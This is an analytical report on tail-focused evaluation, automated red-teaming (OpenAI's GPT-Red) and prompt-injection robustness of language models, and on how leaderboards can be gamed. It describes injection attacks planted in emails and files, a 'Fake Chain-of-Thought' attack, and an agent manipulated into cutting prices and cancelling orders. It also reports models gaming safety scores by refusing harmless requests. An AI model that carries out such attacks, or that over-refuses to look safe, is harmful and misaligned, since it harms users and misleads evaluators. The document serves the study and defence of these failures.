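The evidence on products is indirect. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect attacks on them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or thought they were likely targets. Neither study counted how many vision systems used adversarial training, and practice may have changed since.

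Low adoption would be easy to explain, because a company that deploys a robust classifier accepts more errors on ordinary images in return for protection against an attacker who may never come. A real attacker also doesn't have to keep changes within 8 steps per colour value, and could put a sticker on the object instead. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. The newest entry that Bunzel found in July 2026 dates from 2024, so research on the benchmark seems to have slowed too.

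### WILDS and DomainBed

Models can also fail badly without an attacker, on data unlike most of what they were trained on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced the WILDS benchmark in 2020, and it grew to ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One dataset contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the images from one of those hospitals are used only for testing.

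Each dataset has its own leaderboard. For online comments, the score is accuracy in the worst group, with groups defined by which identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. For satellite images, it is accuracy in the worst region of the world. For product reviews, it is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so nine in ten reviewers get better results. The hospital score is average accuracy on images from the unseen hospital.

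The WILDS researchers compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Satellite images, worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Tissue images, unseen hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |

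Group DRO helped a lot with the comments, where every group in the test also appeared in training. The other three tests used data from later years, new reviewers or a new hospital. An algorithm can't give extra weight to a hospital that isn't in its training data, and making performance more equal across the training hospitals doesn't necessarily improve it at a new one.

Ordinary training did even better on DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It uses seven image datasets that each combine several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one of the sources and is tested on the one left out. When every method got the same network and the same amount of tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, partly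 because they compared their methods with a weakly tuned baseline. DomainBed's headline score averages over the left-out sources, so the result is more about unfamiliar data than about the worst group.

Later work mostly improved the data and the starting model. In 2021 the WILDS team added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets, but the methods designed to use it had limited success. Goyal and colleagues then reported the highest score so far on the WILDS wildlife-camera dataset in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2022). They started from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and continued training it with its original average-loss objective.

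WILDS gave entrants a reason to raise accuracy on difficult data, but it did not lead most of them to adopt a worst-group objective. This was reasonable, because broad pre-training often raised scores more than such an objective did. Public evidence that WILDS changed how companies train commercial products is hard to find.

### How GPT-Red attacks and trains OpenAI's models

OpenAI was training language models to attack other models well before its current system. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker that earned rewards for successful prompt injections and for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. In July 2026 the company announced a much larger version. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns by self-play against a varied set of defender models:

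1. The attacker receives a scenario that specifies what it controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. It writes an attack, sees how the defender responds, and tries again.
3. The attacker earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task.
4. Both sides learn from the result, so the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks as the defenders improve.

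After self-play, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker precursors in training each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI says GPT-Red used compute on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, and keeps it separate from the models it releases.

To test GPT-Red on new scenarios, OpenAI rebuilt the environments from the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side had, and an automated attacker could easily have made more. The result also measures the attacker's strength against an older model, not a new model's robustness.

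GPT-Red also attacked a real product, Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of Vendy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### Did the training make GPT-5.6 more robust?

In OpenAI's most widely quoted result, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions that should take priority over the user's own. Indirect attacks, which are planted in emails, web pages or files, succeeded far more often. TechRepublic reports that an August update to OpenAI's system card put their average success rate against Sol at 3.77%, or about one attempt in 27, compared with one in 2,000 for direct attacks.

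An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports only that the rate against Sol is below 10%. That is a large improvement, but this type of attack could still succeed 100 times as often as the average attack.

The scores of successive models support OpenAI's account, though other training clearly helped too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports robustness scores (higher is better) for known attacks through connectors and for stronger attacks through search and function calls.

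| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Most of the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2, before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's precursors in training. The card also lists a perfect connector score for GPT-5.5, up from the 0.963 reported in the spring. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from recent versions of its older models, so a model's score can change after release.

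The gains didn't clearly extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI measures these with a tail metric, the defender's worst-case success rate as the attacker's budget grows. Sol's results were similar to GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI was still revising the test and treats the results as directional rather than precise.

Sol also improved little on the outside benchmark built by Gray Swan. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5. With a single attempt, the rate against Sol was 3.1%, which is consistent with the 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests. The small improvement over GPT-5.5 suggests that the final round of training against GPT-Red added little protection against the attacks that Gray Swan had collected from people.

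The two sets of tests also gave different results for the smaller models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did slightly better than Sol, with an attack success rate of 2.94%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did much worse, with a rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. Luna may have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red writes without becoming equally robust to others.

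### Did robustness cost anything this time?

OpenAI states that the training left all normal capabilities unaffected and that it tested whether the models had begun to refuse legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either. Comparing a model with adversarial training to the same model without it, as Bunzel did for image classifiers, would settle the matter. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 is not a substitute, because a newer model would normally be more capable anyway, which could hide a small loss from the training.

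There are reasons to expect a smaller drop in ordinary performance than on RobustBench. An agent that ignores a planted instruction can usually carry on with the user's task, and OpenAI rewarded its defenders for doing so. A robust image classifier has to stop using fine pixel patterns that help it classify ordinary images. But some legitimate work requires an agent to follow instructions it finds in a file, and a model that has learned to distrust such text could do this work less well.

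### What Anthropic and Google do

Anthropic and Google train against prompt injections too. Anthropic said in a November 2025 post on browser agents that it plants injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated by the company's own automated attackers.

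In Anthropic's coding test, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Claude Opus 5. In a public challenge described by Willison, people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. Willison thinks the labs' training appears to make these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, similarly argues that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but he considers a general solution impossible.

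So unlike adversarial training for image classifiers, this training has reached products that many people use.

### Why did developers train against injections?

Public scores may be one reason companies train for worst-case performance, since a company that publicises its ranking on a benchmark has some incentive to train for it. Anthropic advertised the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark in its summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card. When Opus 5 came out, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as more excited that it was "our least prompt injectable model yet" than about any of its other test scores.

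Mythos 5, the model with the advertised score, did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's own browsing test without safeguards, although it had done better on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the browsing test, 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Training aimed at the public benchmark could explain this reversal, but so could differences between the two tests.

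The dates are evidence against public scores being the original cause. OpenAI published its work on automated attackers in December 2024, three months before Gray Swan's first large competition for agents began. It also kept investing after its models had reached the ceiling on common robustness tests. The near-identical results for GPT-5.5 and Sol would be surprising if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 mainly to climb Gray Swan's ranking.

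Training can also influence benchmarks. A developer that already trains against prompt injections has reason to support a public test that supplies new ones, as several did with the 2026 competition.

Direct evidence for customer demand is weak. Two days after the GPT-Red announcement, Schmidt and Xu (2026), analysts at the consultancy Gartner, predicted in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* that vendors with automated red-teaming would earn trust as customers' needs and regulators' expectations changed. Their forecast doesn't show that customers had asked for this training. Still, a company would struggle to sell an agent that reads email and spends money if any stranger could take control of it with a message.

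Past incidents may have mattered less than the fear of future ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as finding and patching exploits before attackers use them. It calls the browser agent a more valuable target because it can do more of a user's work. This fits Grosse and colleagues' 2022 finding that organisations had more defences if they expected to be attacked. Fear of attack may also explain why developers of agents adopted adversarial training when makers of vision systems apparently didn't.

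The companies' own security aims are therefore the best-supported explanation, though they are hard to separate from the wish to sell agents. Public scores may have added to the effort, especially at Anthropic. The evidence that public scores influenced training would be stronger if a developer had done badly in a public ranking, changed its training in response, and then done better against attacks it hadn't seen.

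## Would tail-focused leaderboards change which objectives developers choose?

No past benchmark clearly changed a developer's training objective, so the case that a new one would do so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers train for what leaderboards rank.
2. A tail metric would put models in a different order.
3. Buyers or regulators would act on that order.
4. Developers can improve the tail at a tolerable cost.

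There is decent evidence that developers respond to rankings and that tail metrics change how models rank, but little evidence that buyers would act on a tail ranking. Even if all four premises hold, a developer may be able to raise its tail score with better data or a filter and keep training for the average.

### Do developers train for what is ranked?

Kalai and colleagues, who studied how scoring encourages guessing, hold that they do. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe the incentive with a model in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff, averaged over its rivals, is

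Σ over abilities k of [ w_k × P(beating the rival on k) ] − cost of investment

where w_k is the weight of ability k in the ranking. If the weight is zero, improving that ability earns nothing. Doubling the weight doubles the return on any given improvement, so whoever sets the weights could steer investment.

Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. For each additional ten points a developer was behind the leader in a category, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more there. The estimate was positive for 10 of 12 developers. Chance could explain some of this, since an unluckily low rating tends to rise the next time, but their checks suggest that noise alone doesn't explain it. They acknowledge that the data don't show rankings caused the improvement. A developer might work on its weakest area because customers complain about it, or because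 it is the easiest to improve.

These results are also about developers' effort rather than their choice of objective. A developer can catch up in mathematics by adding mathematics problems to its training data while still maximising average reward.

### Would a tail metric reorder the models?

*SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms such as bias, compares models by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts (CVaR). Models with similar average risk overall differed widely on this measure. Conley and Chang also argue against relying on averages when measuring attacks, based on the gaps they found between single messages and conversations.

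Model rankings on a tail-focused leaderboard would depend heavily on the test used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. The small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second to last on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports that different benchmarks give contradictory rankings. If several tail-focused leaderboards existed, a developer could advertise the one on which it did best.

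### Would buyers or regulators act on it?

Buyers tend to use highly ranked models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But good models would attract both votes and customers even if no customer looked at the ranking. Arena's rating is also an average, so these findings are little evidence of whether buyers would consider a tail score.

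Buyers have more reason to care about reliability when an agent acts alone than when it assists a person who can catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent beyond a trial. Princeton's summary of the study goes further and calls for reliability certification. Evidence that many buyers already follow either proposal is hard to find.

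The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

All three thresholds apply to averages. The standard allows a bank of 2,000 test questions with as few as 50 on one of the main risks. A model that failed all 50 would lose only 2.5 points and could still pass. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then retesting it, which a developer can do without changing the training objective. Its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures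 are.

American and European rules are less specific:

- A US government memo of December 2025 requires federal agencies to enforce two principles when they buy language models. The Department of Energy (2026) lists them as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neither is a limit on a failure rate.
- A proposed purchasing clause would cover security protocols and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It was still a draft in August, when a technology trade group submitted ACT's *Public Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026).
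- Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require robustness testing of high-risk systems from December 2027. Conley and Chang point out that it doesn't specify whether the tests should use single messages or conversations.

### Can developers improve the tail at a tolerable cost?

In past work, tail-focused training has reduced average performance by varying amounts. Worst-group training on the hair-colour task lowered average accuracy by about two points but greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. Adversarial training of image classifiers roughly tripled their error rate on ordinary images.

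Policies X and Y, the two imaginary versions of a model, are between these extremes. Switching from X to Y lowers the average score by two points and raises the rare group's score by 25. Many customers would accept that, but a developer also has to consider its place on leaderboards that rank by averages. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. As the top models get closer together, a small drop in average score moves a developer down more places.

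Rabanser and colleagues warn that training for consistency may also conflict with the exploration a model needs to discover new strategies.

A leaderboard also has to be able to measure the tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that evaluations must cover rare harmful outputs and that it is feasible to estimate how often they occur. To help find these outputs, its method builds an unsafe version of the model. This requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside organisation couldn't use the method on a closed model without the developer's help.

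### Better tail scores from the same objective

The main reason to doubt that tail-focused leaderboards would change objectives is that developers have easier ways to improve a tail score. Average objectives are stable and don't need much compute, while CVaR training makes little use of most of the answers it samples, so developers have good reason to try other methods before CVaR.

Developers could improve their tail scores without changing the training objective. They could change the data, since sampling every group equally sometimes works nearly as well as group DRO. They could also add a filter, such as the probes Anthropic used to cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 by four fifths without changing the model. Even changing a setting can be enough, since Grok 4.1 Fast resisted attacks in conversations far better with reasoning switched on.

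How much a filter improves a developer's rank depends on what the leaderboard counts. The probes would have raised the rank if it counted the attacker's successful attempts, but not if it counted the scenarios broken, because the attacker still broke every scenario. To rise in the second kind of ranking, a developer would need a much better filter or a more robust model, and adversarial training is the best-tested way to make a model more robust.

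Other pressures may matter more than rankings, and could lead developers to adopt tail objectives without a leaderboard. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after its flattering GPT-4o update failed publicly, and it seems to have trained against prompt injection mainly for its own security aims. Liability is another pressure. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for information their chatbots provide. A company that may have to pay for a single wrong answer has a reason to prevent it, whatever the company's leaderboard rank.

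### When a safety score tracks general capability

A tail-focused leaderboard would also give developers little reason to change objectives if models could climb it just by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks behave this way. They took 26 chat models' scores on a range of ability tests and combined them into the single weighted score that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of it. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

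| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| ANLI | Sentence pairs chosen to fool older models | 0.815 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.428 |
| GCG | Resisting strings of text found by an algorithm | −0.284 |

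The paper's title is its term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A developer could have risen in the first three rankings by training a larger model with its usual objective, but could not have counted on this in the jailbreak tests, where more capable models did slightly worse.

Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak link in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, though in the other direction. Models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA had a correlation of −0.31 with the success rate of attacks on them, so more capable models were slightly more robust. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to +0.29. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability. If they are right, rankings based on attacks are the most likely to reward a change in training.

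Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A random ranking would also have a low correlation with capability.

The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on the same questions, while calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201. In the February 2026 version of their study, Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to measure predictability, which makes up a third of their overall reliability score. That third may therefore rise as models get more accurate, even if their calibration does not improve.

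### Gaming a tail score

If the attacks are fixed, a developer can train on them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to include in training to put a chosen model first. That number depends on the rule for combining the results, so an organiser can make this kind of gaming harder by changing the rule, without writing new questions.

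A model can also get a better safety score by refusing too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between how safe models appeared and how often they refused harmless borderline questions. Training can also lead to excessive refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search agent with rewards for both safety and helpfulness. Without the helpfulness reward, the agent refused more than twice as often on a test of excessive refusal.

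In some cases, a model doesn't even have to read the question. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

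A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, π. Its score is therefore

2π / (1 + π)

On R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. If the score were instead the average of the model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, this strategy would get 0.5, the same as random guessing. China's standard deals with the problem by limiting how often a model may refuse ordinary questions.

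Redefining the groups can also raise a worst-group score without any change to the model. Policy X gets 45% in the rare group. If its developer persuades the organiser to merge that group with an equal number of common questions, on which X gets 95%, the reported worst-group accuracy rises to 70%.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms have more reason to push benchmarks towards their own strengths as the stakes rise. Firms already help write some of the rules; Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted China's standard. That doesn't show that they bent the rules in their favour, and an organiser may need their expertise.

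### Four leaderboard designs

An organiser can reward better tail performance in several ways. The table applies four of them to policies X and Y, with an ordinary leaderboard for comparison. The last row assumes that the rare inputs contain planted instructions, so each attack has a 55% chance of success against X and a 30% chance against Y.

| Design | Policy X | Policy Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
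| Mean only | 90% | 88% | X |
| Mean, with a separate column for the worst group | 90%, 45% | 88%, 70% | Depends on the column |
| Mean, among models with at least 60% in the worst group | Excluded | 88% | Y |
| Weighted sum: 90% mean, 10% worst group | 85.5 | 86.2 | Y |
| Hidden attacks, success within three attempts | 91% | 66% | Y |

**A separate column** gives buyers the most information and requires the least agreement about what matters. Princeton's leaderboard already shows reliability separately from accuracy. Y benefits from this design only if buyers look at the second column, and X's developer can still advertise X's top rank in the first column.

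The column should also use a simple statistic. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested a more complex one, the tail index, which measures how heavy a tail is separately from how much of the distribution lies in it. On a standard test of toxic language, Zhou's checks caught three kinds of false positive, and Zhou rejected the claim that the index added useful information. Worst-group accuracy and CVaR are easier to interpret, but they also need large samples.

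**A floor** turns the tail into an entry requirement. Rabanser and colleagues favour something similar for safety, which they treat as a hard constraint. The matching training objective is to

maximise mean accuracy, subject to worst-group accuracy ≥ 60%

This rewards a developer for reaching 60% in the rare group and then stopping. A policy with 92% in the common group and 60% in the rare one would average 88.8% and beat Y. The ranking also depends on the floor. A 40% floor would put X first, and a 75% floor would exclude both X and Y.

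A model can also pass a floor by luck. Suppose the floor is 60% on 100 questions from the rare group. A model with a true accuracy of 55% has about an 18% chance of passing. If its developer can enter ten equally good variants, each tested on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. Limiting each developer to three variants, as Singh and colleagues proposed for the arena, would reduce that chance to about 45%.

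**A weighted sum** lets a developer trade the tail against the mean. With weight w on the worst group, the score is

(1 − w) × mean + w × worst group

With weight w on the worst group's score and the rest on the mean, X scores 90 − 45w and Y scores 88 − 18w, so Y wins if w is above 2/27, or about 7.4%. At a weight of 10%, the rare group counts for 19% of the total, because it also makes up a tenth of the mean. As long as the same group remains the worst, the score is equivalent to an ordinary average over a test with more rare questions. A developer could do well on it by adding such questions to its training data, so this design gives the least reason to change the objective.

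Hidden attacks with a stated limit on attempts make it harder for developers to train on the test. Dziemian and colleagues plan to renew their attacks every quarter and keep most of them unpublished. Since developers don't know which attacks will come next, they have more reason to search for their models' failures during training, for example through adversarial training.

The attack budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed, has to suit the models being ranked. With three attempts, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time against X and 66% against Y. With ten, it succeeds almost always against X and 97% of the time against Y, so a ranking at that budget would barely show Y's improvement. Publishing results at several budgets would avoid this. The organiser would also have to run older models on each new set of attacks, because a lower success rate might otherwise mean only that the new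 attacks were weaker.
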